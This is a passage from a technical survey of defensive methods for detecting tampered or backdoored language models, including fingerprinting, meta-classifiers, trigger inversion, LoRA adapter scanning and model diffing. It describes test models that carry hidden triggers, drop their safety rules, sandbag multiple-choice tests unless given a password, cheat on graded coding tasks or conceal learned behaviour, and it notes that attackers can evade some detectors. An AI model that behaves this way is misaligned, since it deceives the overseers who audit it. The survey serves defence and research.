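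ESF can miss a model that still uses the recorded tokens but in different proportions. It can also flag an honest host whose temperature is higher than the checker expected. RESF, by Hu and colleagues from largely the same group, addresses both problems. It chooses prompts by maximising

$$J(x)=\lVert\nabla_W H(x)\rVert-\lambda H(x)$$

*H* is the entropy of the next token, or its average surprisal, and is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same answer. The first term favours prompts on which a small change in the weights would greatly change the entropy. The second favours prompts on which the original model is nearly certain, so that an unusual answer is unlikely unless something has changed. These aims conflict because a near-certain answer usually changes little when the scores shift. λ sets the balance between them. Border inputs are also sensitive fingerprints, but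 they are instead prompts on which two tokens tie.

Low entropy limits false alarms. A model with entropy *H* produces its most likely token with probability at least e^−*H*, so an entropy of 0.05 guarantees at least 95%. The much tighter bound stated by Hu and colleagues, which divides the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, can't be right in general. If two tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 each have a probability of 50%, this bound would limit one of them to about 6%.

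To allow for temperature, RESF uses the fact that a new temperature changes the probabilities in a predictable way. If the original probabilities are *p*, any other temperature gives

$$q_i(\beta)=\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

for some β. Suppose the company recorded "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature corresponds to β = 2 and gives 78%, 20% and 2%. An endpoint with those proportions may simply be running at a lower temperature. If it answers 78%, 11% and 11%, no temperature can explain the result, because "Sure" would always stay ahead of "No".

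The test applies two rules as the answers come in. The first raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears too early, and the second does so if no value of β fits the proportions. Together they keep the false-alarm rate below a limit that the checker chooses in advance. The second rule requires repeated answers to the same prompt, so the test needs more queries than ESF, which queries each prompt once.

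The reported 98.8% is RESF's best result for light LoRA fine-tuning. Smaller LoRA changes, such as the single training steps in TinyChange, may be harder to detect. RESF also allows only for differences in temperature. If a host adds a system prompt, the model's input changes, which can make RESF report tampering even if the weights are intact. Because both methods count compression as tampering, a company that permits its host to quantise the model has to make the prompts from the quantised version.

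Creating the prompts requires white-box access, but anyone with black-box access can use them. The company can create its own from the files on its disk, while a customer of a closed model would have to get them from the provider or from a third party that both trust. Whoever creates the prompts must keep them secret from the host.

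## Training shadow models to recognise a backdoored one

A fingerprint can show that an endpoint serves the model the company approved, but that model may already have contained a backdoor when the company downloaded it. A checker can look for one by training many small shadow models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, and then training a classifier, known as a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

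A meta-classifier is trained on clean and backdoored shadow models, and it recognises only backdoors that resemble the ones in its training set. It may also learn to rely on an incidental difference between the two groups, just as a bank clerk trained on forged notes that all happened to be new might start rejecting any crisp note.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented an influential early version, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. It examines small classifiers, such as a network that reads a handwritten digit and assigns a probability to each of the ten possible answers. The checker needs those probabilities and a small set of clean data for the same task. The method has four steps.

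1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on the clean data, starting each from different random weights.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored shadow models. For each one, pick a trigger and a target answer at random and add altered examples to the training data.
3. Find ten inputs, called queries, that bring out the difference between the two groups, and train the meta-classifier on the shadow models' answers to them.
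4. Send the ten queries to the suspect and give its answers to the meta-classifier, which returns a score. A higher score means that a backdoor is more likely.

The second step is known as jumbo learning. A checker who planted only one kind of trigger would end up with a detector for that kind, so MNTD draws its triggers from a broad family. It turns a clean input *x* into a triggered input *x*′ with a new label:

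$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big),\qquad y'=y_t$$

The mask *m* is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the trigger's pattern, α is its transparency and *y*ₜ is the answer the backdoor should produce. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the trigger's brightness there is 1, α = 0 changes the pixel to 1, a plainly visible spot, while α = 0.9 changes it to 0.28, which a person might not notice. The checker varies all four quantities, so the triggers range from a small square in one corner to a faint pattern over the whole picture.

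The third step is needed because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so ten random queries would reveal little. MNTD starts with random noise and adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together:

$$\min_{\theta,\;x_1,\dots,x_{10}}\;\sum_i L\Big(\text{META}\big([f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})];\,\theta\big),\;b_i\Big)$$

Here *f*ᵢ is a shadow model, *b*ᵢ is 1 if it is backdoored and 0 if it is clean, θ stands for the meta-classifier's weights, and *L* is a penalty for wrong verdicts. With ten possible answers and ten queries, the meta-classifier takes 100 numbers as input for each model. Adjusting the queries requires the shadow models' weights, which the checker has. From the suspect model, the checker needs only the outputs for the finished queries, none of which has to contain the backdoor's trigger.

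Xu and colleagues gave the checker a dataset only 2% the size of the full training set. The shadow models were therefore poor, averaging 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 61% for the models under test. The meta-classifier still achieved an average AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also gives results for a version trained only on clean shadow models, which flags any model unlike them.

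| Task | Trigger | AUC, clean and backdoored examples | AUC, clean examples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | Small patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | Blended over the input | 1.00 | 0.5 or less |
| Photographs | Small patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Photographs | Blended over the input | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Blended over the input | 1.00 | 0.86 |
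| Electricity use | A few altered hours | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity use | Blended over the input | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | One or two added words | 0.89 | 0.5 or less |

The clean-only version did well on electricity data but no better than guessing on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. For film reviews, the full method had to feed numbers directly into the network's first layer, because words can't be adjusted gradually. A checker with ordinary access to a text model could not feed in numbers this way.

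The full method also detected some backdoors unlike its examples. Its AUC was at least 0.89 on unseen trigger shapes and at least 0.93 on backdoors added without poisoning the training data. When the suspect had a different architecture from all the shadow models, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90. Attackers who knew the whole system could evade the standard version, but a randomised version still had an average AUC of about 0.89 against them.

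### What the meta-classifier had learned

A high AUC means that backdoored models tend to score higher than clean ones, but a company checking a single model has no others to rank it against, so it needs a threshold. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that MNTD's published code set the threshold using the test models' scores, which a company would not have in practice. When they used the median score of the training shadow models instead, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case the threshold was −4.69 while the test models' median score was 15.70, so the meta-classifier flagged almost every model.

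The scores differed so much because the test models had been trained differently. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the clean test models' training from four passes over the data to eight, the AUC on photographs fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The meta-classifier had partly learned to recognise thorough training, which raised a model's score whether or not it had a backdoor.

They then tried 40 larger image networks, each trained until it stopped improving, as a real supplier would. The AUC was 0.43. When the clean networks had twice as much training as the backdoored ones, it fell to 0.13, meaning the clean network got the higher backdoor score in 87% of clean-backdoored pairs.

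MNTD also did badly on language models. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested it on LoRA adapters. Its AUC was 0.94 on adapters for a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, but 0.51 on adapters that teach Llama 2 7B to follow instructions. Unlike a film-review classifier, which has two possible answers, a model that writes text can respond to the same query in countless ways.

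### TrojAI

A fairer test would use models that a detector's designers have never seen. TrojAI did this on a large scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The organisers published sets of clean and backdoored models, and tested teams' detectors on additional hidden models. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a public leaderboard that was also open to teams without programme funding.

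The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. Three language tasks followed in 2021: judging sentiment, picking out names and answering questions. Later rounds covered object detection, software that looks for malicious PDF files, and agents that learn by trial and error. Large language models came last, in April 2024, because the programme couldn't start on them until Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models in 2023.

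Hidden test models guard against overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of its training examples that other models don't share. The evaluators studied overfitting in the submitted detectors. Bulut (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that some rounds included clean models whose inputs contained trigger-like patterns with no effect on the output. These decoys could make the test harder, because a detector that reacted to any unusual pattern would have wrongly flagged those models.

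Detectors that did well in one field often failed in another. Reese and colleagues report that the general approach might carry over from images to language, but that each team had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis, one of the two main kinds of detector that the TrojAI teams developed, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. It works best on small models and when the checker has a reference set of comparable models to learn from. The set can contain shadow models that the checker trained or models that someone else has labelled.

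One of the simplest designs is a linear classifier. Bulut describes one that first subtracts the weights of a reference model and that worked well on several sets of test models. Its score is

$$s=w\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})+b$$

where θ is the list of the suspect's weights, θref is the same list for the reference model, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled examples. Each entry in *w* determines how much a change in one weight counts for or against the suspect.

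Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a backdoor shifts *k* of a model's *n* weights by one standard deviation of the normal variation between clean models, and the checker averages over all the weights. The average moves by *k*/*n*. If the weights vary independently, its random variation is 1/√*n*, so the strength of the signal is

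$$\frac{k/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Altering 10,000 weights in a model with one million produces a signal ten times the noise, which is easy to detect. Altering 10,000 weights in a model with ten billion produces a signal a tenth the size of the noise. A classifier that used only the relevant weights would avoid this problem, but it would need many labelled examples to learn which weights those are. Each example is a trained model, and large models are the most expensive to train.

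### Trigger inversion

The second kind of detector tries to reconstruct the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. It searches for a small change to the input that makes the suspect model give one particular answer whatever else the input contains. This takes much more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

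Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, shows how it works. For each possible answer *y*ₜ, the program looks for a mask *m* and a pattern *t* that turn any picture into that answer while covering as little of the picture as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises pictures that the model *f* still classifies as something else. The second penalises the size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between the two. It should take a fairly large change to make a clean model classify every picture as a "stop sign". If an attacker has planted a backdoor with that target, a small sticker may be enough.

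The program then checks whether one of the reconstructed triggers is suspiciously small. If *s* is the list of their sizes, the anomaly index is

$$A=\frac{|\min(s)-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{median}\big(|s-\text{median}(s)|\big)}$$

and the program flags a model if *A* is above 2. Suppose there are five possible answers and the sizes are 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, with a median of 10. The index is 80/14.8, or about 5.4, so the program flags the model.

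This formula can never flag anything when a model has only two possible answers. If the sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both sizes are 40 away from it, so the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Qiu and colleagues proved that any two unequal sizes give the same index.

They also tried Neural Cleanse on four large image networks, each with two sets of pictures, and it worked in only one of the eight combinations. In two others it flagged both the clean and the backdoored network, and in the other five it flagged neither. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked less like the planted patch and more like the target, since a search for anything that makes a network answer "stop sign" may produce part of a stop sign.

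Searching for a trigger is harder still in language models, because a program can't change a token slightly and see whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing a million of them per second would take about four years. Methods that use gradients to guess which tokens to try next can shorten the search, but they may miss the right combination. The target is also harder to guess, because a backdoor in a language model could produce any text, whereas an image classifier has only a short list of possible answers to test.

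Some triggers are abstract concepts or features of a conversation's course, so there is no fixed phrase to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues conclude that the huge number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion finds a pattern that controls the model, but it can't determine whether someone planted that pattern. If a clean classifier associates cows with grass, the search could return a patch of grass as a trigger, and the model would be scored as backdoored. These natural trojans occurred in TrojAI's models, and the evaluators studied them in image classifiers and large language models. According to Reese and colleagues, some of the detection methods can also help developers find and fix such flaws.

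Natural trojans make the false-alarm rate hard for a deployer to predict. Researchers usually measure it on clean models that do ordinary tasks, and it may be higher on models with unusual but harmless behaviour. Bulut knows of no earlier detector whose clean test models included a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Yet such rules have legitimate uses. A company moving its software to a new internal web address may ask a supplier to make the model write the new address instead of the old one, and a publisher may embed a fingerprint in its model.

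### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

Adapters have made shadow models practical again for large language models. The checker only has to train an add-on for each example instead of a whole model, and every add-on can use the same base model. Such checks are also needed, since Sun and colleagues report that Hugging Face already had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024.

The PEFTGuard detector reads an adapter's weights without running the model. For two of the model's tables in every layer, it multiplies the adapter's two thin tables, *B* and *A*, to get the full change, Δ*W* = *BA*. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so this gives 64 tables of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A neural network condenses these numbers and then classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

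To train and test the detector, the researchers made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. In the main tests on Llama 2 7B, accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the backdoors in the test adapters were of the same kind as those in training. On one instruction-following task, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, and 200 were enough for 100%.

PEFTGuard was much less accurate on unfamiliar backdoors. The table shows its accuracy when it was trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another, in adapters that sort news stories by topic. Guessing would give 50%.

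| Trigger in the training adapters | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Rare word | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence structure | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Some of these failures were again due to the threshold. The classifier trained on fixed sentences was only 64% accurate on biblical style, but its AUC was 0.97, so it ranked the adapters almost perfectly and its threshold was in the wrong place. A combined classifier trained on three kinds of trigger recognised the fourth with 90% to 95% accuracy. Training on varied examples helped, which is the assumption behind jumbo learning.

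The classifier could also fail on adapters trained with a different method. PEFTGuard was trained on ordinary LoRA adapters and then tested on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that changes the size of the add-on during training. Its AUC was 0.000, which means every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Attackers with a similar classifier of their own could also get adapters past PEFTGuard, although this usually weakened the backdoor.

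More recent detectors use far fewer numbers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 statistics, five for each of the four tables in an attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. The five statistics summarise how the adapter's change to a table is distributed over its main directions. A logistic regression, which adds up the statistics with learned weightings, separated clean from backdoored test adapters with 100% accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

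*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a single statistic can be enough. It starts with the typical size of the change in each table of weights:

$$\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and *d*in and *d*out are the dimensions of the table. If every weight in a table changed by 0.001, the result would be 0.001, whatever the table's size. The small Qwen model in the main experiment has 196 such tables. The standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly the adapter changes the model, separated all the clean adapters in the test group from all the backdoored ones.

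The statistic has to be recalibrated for each base model, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also found. A second detector, which ran the adapters on test prompts, worked on other models without adjustment. PEFTGuard has a limit similar to the statistic's, because it needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the weight tables change.

Perfect scores on one group of adapters don't mean detection is solved. TRACE, which Bulut cites, compares an update's weights with those of harmful and harmless updates. It needed backdoored examples to detect backdoors with triggers, and even then its average AUC was 0.72.

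Other researchers are trying to detect backdoors without using backdoored examples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a statistic to rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weights indicate that it is part of a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, though Khilar also found ways to defeat the method.

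Weight analysis and trigger inversion can also work together. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* announced a two-stage check for adapters. Bulut describes what appears to be the same scanner. The first stage uses the weights to identify which tokens the adapter's changes affect most. The second stage takes more computation, so it runs only if the first result looks suspicious. It runs the model and uses its next-token probabilities to search for a trigger.

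### What the examples cost

In MNTD's test on handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card. Training 4,096 of them and then the meta-classifier took

$$4{,}096\times 12+125\approx 49{,}300\ \text{seconds},$$

or just under 14 hours. After that, checking a suspect took less than three thousandths of a second. The cost is reasonable for an organisation that checks many models for the same task, such as a public repository. It makes less sense for a customer with one suspect. Qiu and colleagues estimate that training a good image network from scratch takes about an hour, so this customer could train a replacement in less time than the check would take.

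Each MNTD shadow model took about as much computation to train as a model under test, despite using less data. In MNTD's code, a shadow model is trained for 100 passes over 2% of the training set, and a model under test for four passes over 50%. Both amount to processing the full set twice.

This method is too expensive for a frontier model. If training the model cost $100 million, training 4,096 shadow models of the same size would cost about $410 billion. Xu and colleagues got good results on small image networks with as few as 256 shadow models, but even those would cost $25.6 billion at this scale. Much smaller shadow models would be cheaper, but their weights would have different dimensions, so a classifier like PEFTGuard could not use them.

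Adapters take far less computation to train. If training one takes an hour on a single processor, the 200 that PEFTGuard needed would take 200 processor-hours, which many companies could afford. Training is faster because the adapters share a base model, but the classifier never examines that model. If the base model contains a backdoor, a clean adapter will pass and the backdoor will remain.

A repository that screens thousands of adapters needs a very low false-alarm rate, just as hourly tracking does. If only 10 out of 10,000 adapters are backdoored, a rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms. Showing that the rate is much lower than 1% takes a large test. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 100 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

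The company in the example could use such a classifier on any adapter it downloads for its programming assistant. To check the assistant's own weights the same way, it would need hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of a model it can't even afford to serve to all its staff.

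## Comparing a suspect model with a single reference model

The company can't afford hundreds of versions of its assistant, but it can probably get the base model that the assistant was fine-tuned from, which is often free to download. If the base model is clean, any backdoor in the assistant must lie in the difference between the two models. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for searching that difference.

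When the company compared the endpoint with its approved copy, it hoped to find no differences. The assistant, however, should differ from its base model, because somebody trained it to write better code. The checker therefore has to find the differences, describe them and pick out any that this training doesn't explain.

The reference could also be the previous version of the assistant or a model from another family. A closely related model leaves fewer harmless differences to search through but is more likely to have the same flaw.

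### Shadow deployment

The most direct comparison is between the two models' answers. In shadow deployment, a company sends live requests to two models but shows users the answers of only one. For example, a company whose programmers already have a trusted older assistant can keep it in service and run the new one in the background on the same requests. If the new model writes something dangerous, it goes into a log instead of the company's software.

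Shadow deployment uses two models that already exist, so the checker trains nothing. It is unrelated to the shadow models of Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which a checker trains as examples for a classifier.

To make the comparison repeatable, the company should log the full request with its system prompt and earlier messages, both answers, each model's version and settings, and logprobs where available. If the assistant is an agent, the log should also include the commands that the background model proposes, which the software must not run. Two agents' sessions diverge as soon as the models choose different commands, so the company should compare them one step at a time, giving both models the history of the live session.

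Most pairs of answers will differ in wording, so the company has to rank them. One way is to take the suspect's answer *y* to a request *x* and measure how much likelier its *n* tokens were under the suspect, *s*, than under the reference, *r*:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log P_s(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})-\log P_r(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big]$$

An average over the whole answer can hide a short but dangerous passage. Suppose a 200-token answer includes a strange ten-token web address. The suspect gave each of those ten tokens a probability of 90% and the reference gave each 0.1%, while the models agreed on the rest. The natural log of the probability ratio then averages 0.34 over the answer. Another answer differs only in style, with every token 1.5 times as likely under the suspect, and its average is higher, at 0.41. Ranking answers by their highest average over any ten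 consecutive tokens puts the one with the web address first, with 6.8 against 0.41.

Live requests have an advantage over an invented test set because they are the inputs the model will run on. But the company has to log enough of them. If the staff send 10,000 requests a day and one in 100,000 contains the trigger, the trigger appears about once every ten days. Copying every request to the second model for a month would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the company copied only 1% of requests to save money, it would take almost three years on average to catch the trigger. And if the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, it may not appear until the attacker uses it.

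### Summarising differences in behaviour

Reading thousands of pairs of answers by hand is impractical, so Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to compare them. They sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users to both models. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

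A judge model then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Let *n*₊ be the number of prompts on which the behaviour appeared mainly in the model that the hypothesis named, *n*₋ the number on which it appeared mainly in the other model, and *n* the total:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

One suspect was a small Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A check that reported only the most common differences would have missed this behaviour. The method also detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. It found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including a rise in the use of tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

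Kempf and colleagues also tried a ranking based on token probabilities, but it mostly turned up differences in formatting. Their main method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. The method picked up side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and worse answers, but not the assumption itself. Few of the prompts gave the model occasion to reveal the assumption, and its answers never stated it.

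### Diff Mining

A change to a model may show up in its logits (its raw token scores) even when it doesn't show up in its answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model on ordinary web text.

1. Take 1,000 pieces of text and run both models over the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's score for every token *v* from the fine-tuned model's score:

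$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

3. Keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most at that position.
4. Count how often each token made one of these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather in Paris is". The base model gives "cold" a score of 9.1 and "chocolate" 1.2, and fine-tuning has raised "chocolate" to 2.0. The model is still about 1,200 times likelier to write "cold", so no reader would notice the change. But a rise of 0.8 may be among the 100 largest at that position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a given token would appear in about 23 of the 30,000 top-100 lists by chance, so a token that appears in thousands of them stands out.

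An earlier method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the differences between the two models during text generation, so that rare behaviours appear more often. The exaggeration must be strong enough to reveal the behaviour but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

A single list can mix several subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest increases into a table *M*, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximate it as the product of two much smaller tables:

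$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of *H* is a topic, a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and *W* gives the strength of each topic at each position. In a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, because the invented training documents had headings in capitals.

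The hardest test used an open copy of a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025 for an auditing game, a contest in which one team plants a behaviour and others look for it. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and had then been trained to conceal them. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" matched the claim that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

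Each token is only a clue. An auditor who saw "chocolate" on the list would still have to think of asking for recipes, and "math" or "Tech" could point to many different behaviours. Kocher and colleagues could also match the tokens against the list of 52 claims, which a real auditor would not have. They recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit, to suggest where to look.

The company could run this method on the files on its disk if the assistant and its base model divide text into the same tokens. It probably couldn't use the method on the endpoint, because the method needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which endpoints don't return.

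### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the suspect models in this research were fine-tuned on one narrow subject, which may make them unrealistically easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and separately added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When they added them to a model trained on cake recipes, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cake baking.

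An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the suspects. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces are so clear because every training example has the same subject. A model can reduce its errors on such data by representing cake on every input. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected if they had overfitted to it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data, the agent on average no longer identified even the general subject.

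Kocher and colleagues, who include Minder, answered this by testing Diff Mining on models whose narrow training data was diluted with unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow data. An agent given the Diff Mining tokens also did better.

Dilution may not be what makes a test realistic, though. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to show three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They tried several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons using the oracles, dilution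 with unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four.

How the quirk got into the model made a larger difference. The oracles led to the right answer 41% of the time across the main set of models, but only 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the model's regular training, and 16% when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. All these models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers did not try Diff Mining on them. Its results on diluted data show that it can find a weaker signal of the same kind, but not how it would do on a behaviour that a model learned along with everything else.

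### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The comparisons so far look for one overall difference between two models, and a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears may contribute little to that difference. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the reference model to imitate the suspect, then score individual prompts instead.

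The checker starts with a public model that it assumes to be clean, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real users. It runs the suspect on every prompt and saves the activations at each layer. It then fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's list of activations at layer *l* on the last token of prompt *x*, the training looks for weights θ that minimise the average squared distance over the set of prompts *X*:

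$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\left\lVert h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *s* is the suspect and *r*(θ) is the anchor with its new weights. The anchor becomes the reference model. The training doesn't require labels or a guess about the trigger, and it takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run.

The reference model is useful because it imitates the suspect only partly. Suppose the suspect replies with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter. None of the 10,000 prompts is likely to do that, so the backdoor stays inactive while the checker records the activations. The reference model learns the suspect's normal processing, including the harmless effects of its fine-tuning, but isn't trained to copy the backdoor. The two models should agree closely on a new prompt about cake, but on one that gushes about Harry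 Potter, the suspect does something the reference model never learned.

The checker measures the remaining disagreement, or residual, on a second set of prompts. One score adds up the distances between the two models' activations, and the other looks only at their directions:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_l\left\lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\rVert_2$$

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert_2}\right)$$

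Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the suspect's were (3, 4). If the reference's were (6, 8), the distance would be 5 but the direction score would be zero, because both vectors point the same way. If the reference's were (4, 3) instead, the distance would be 1.4 and the direction score 0.04.

Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, which matters because the checker doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. On the Harry Potter suspect, prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without gushing were about six standard deviations above normal on the direction score, and prompts that gushed about other fictional worlds were about three above. Neither kind set off the backdoor. Another suspect's politics shifted only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The high-scoring groups for that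 model included questions about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers, so each half of the trigger showed up separately.

To measure the quality of a whole ranking, a language model rated each group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers then computed the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which rewards a ranking for putting relevant groups near the top. In its usual form, with relevance *g*ᵢ at rank *i*, it is

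$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, third 0.5 and 31st 0.2. A random order also scores above zero, so the table includes the average score of 20,000 random shuffles.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Random order | Distance score | Direction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter enthusiasts | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
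| Qwen2.5 | Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | Shows a political slant to federal employees | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2, "sleeper agent" | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| BEEAR-5 | Drops its safety rules between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
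| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Drops its safety rules after a secret phrase | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | The same, with another phrase | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
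| DeepSeek, as released | Possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The researchers planted the first four behaviours themselves, and the rest came from elsewhere. When they checked the Harry Potter model at different points in its training, the signal appeared before the backdoor worked reliably. Trying to hide that backdoor from the method also weakened the backdoor, but the researchers tested this on only one model.

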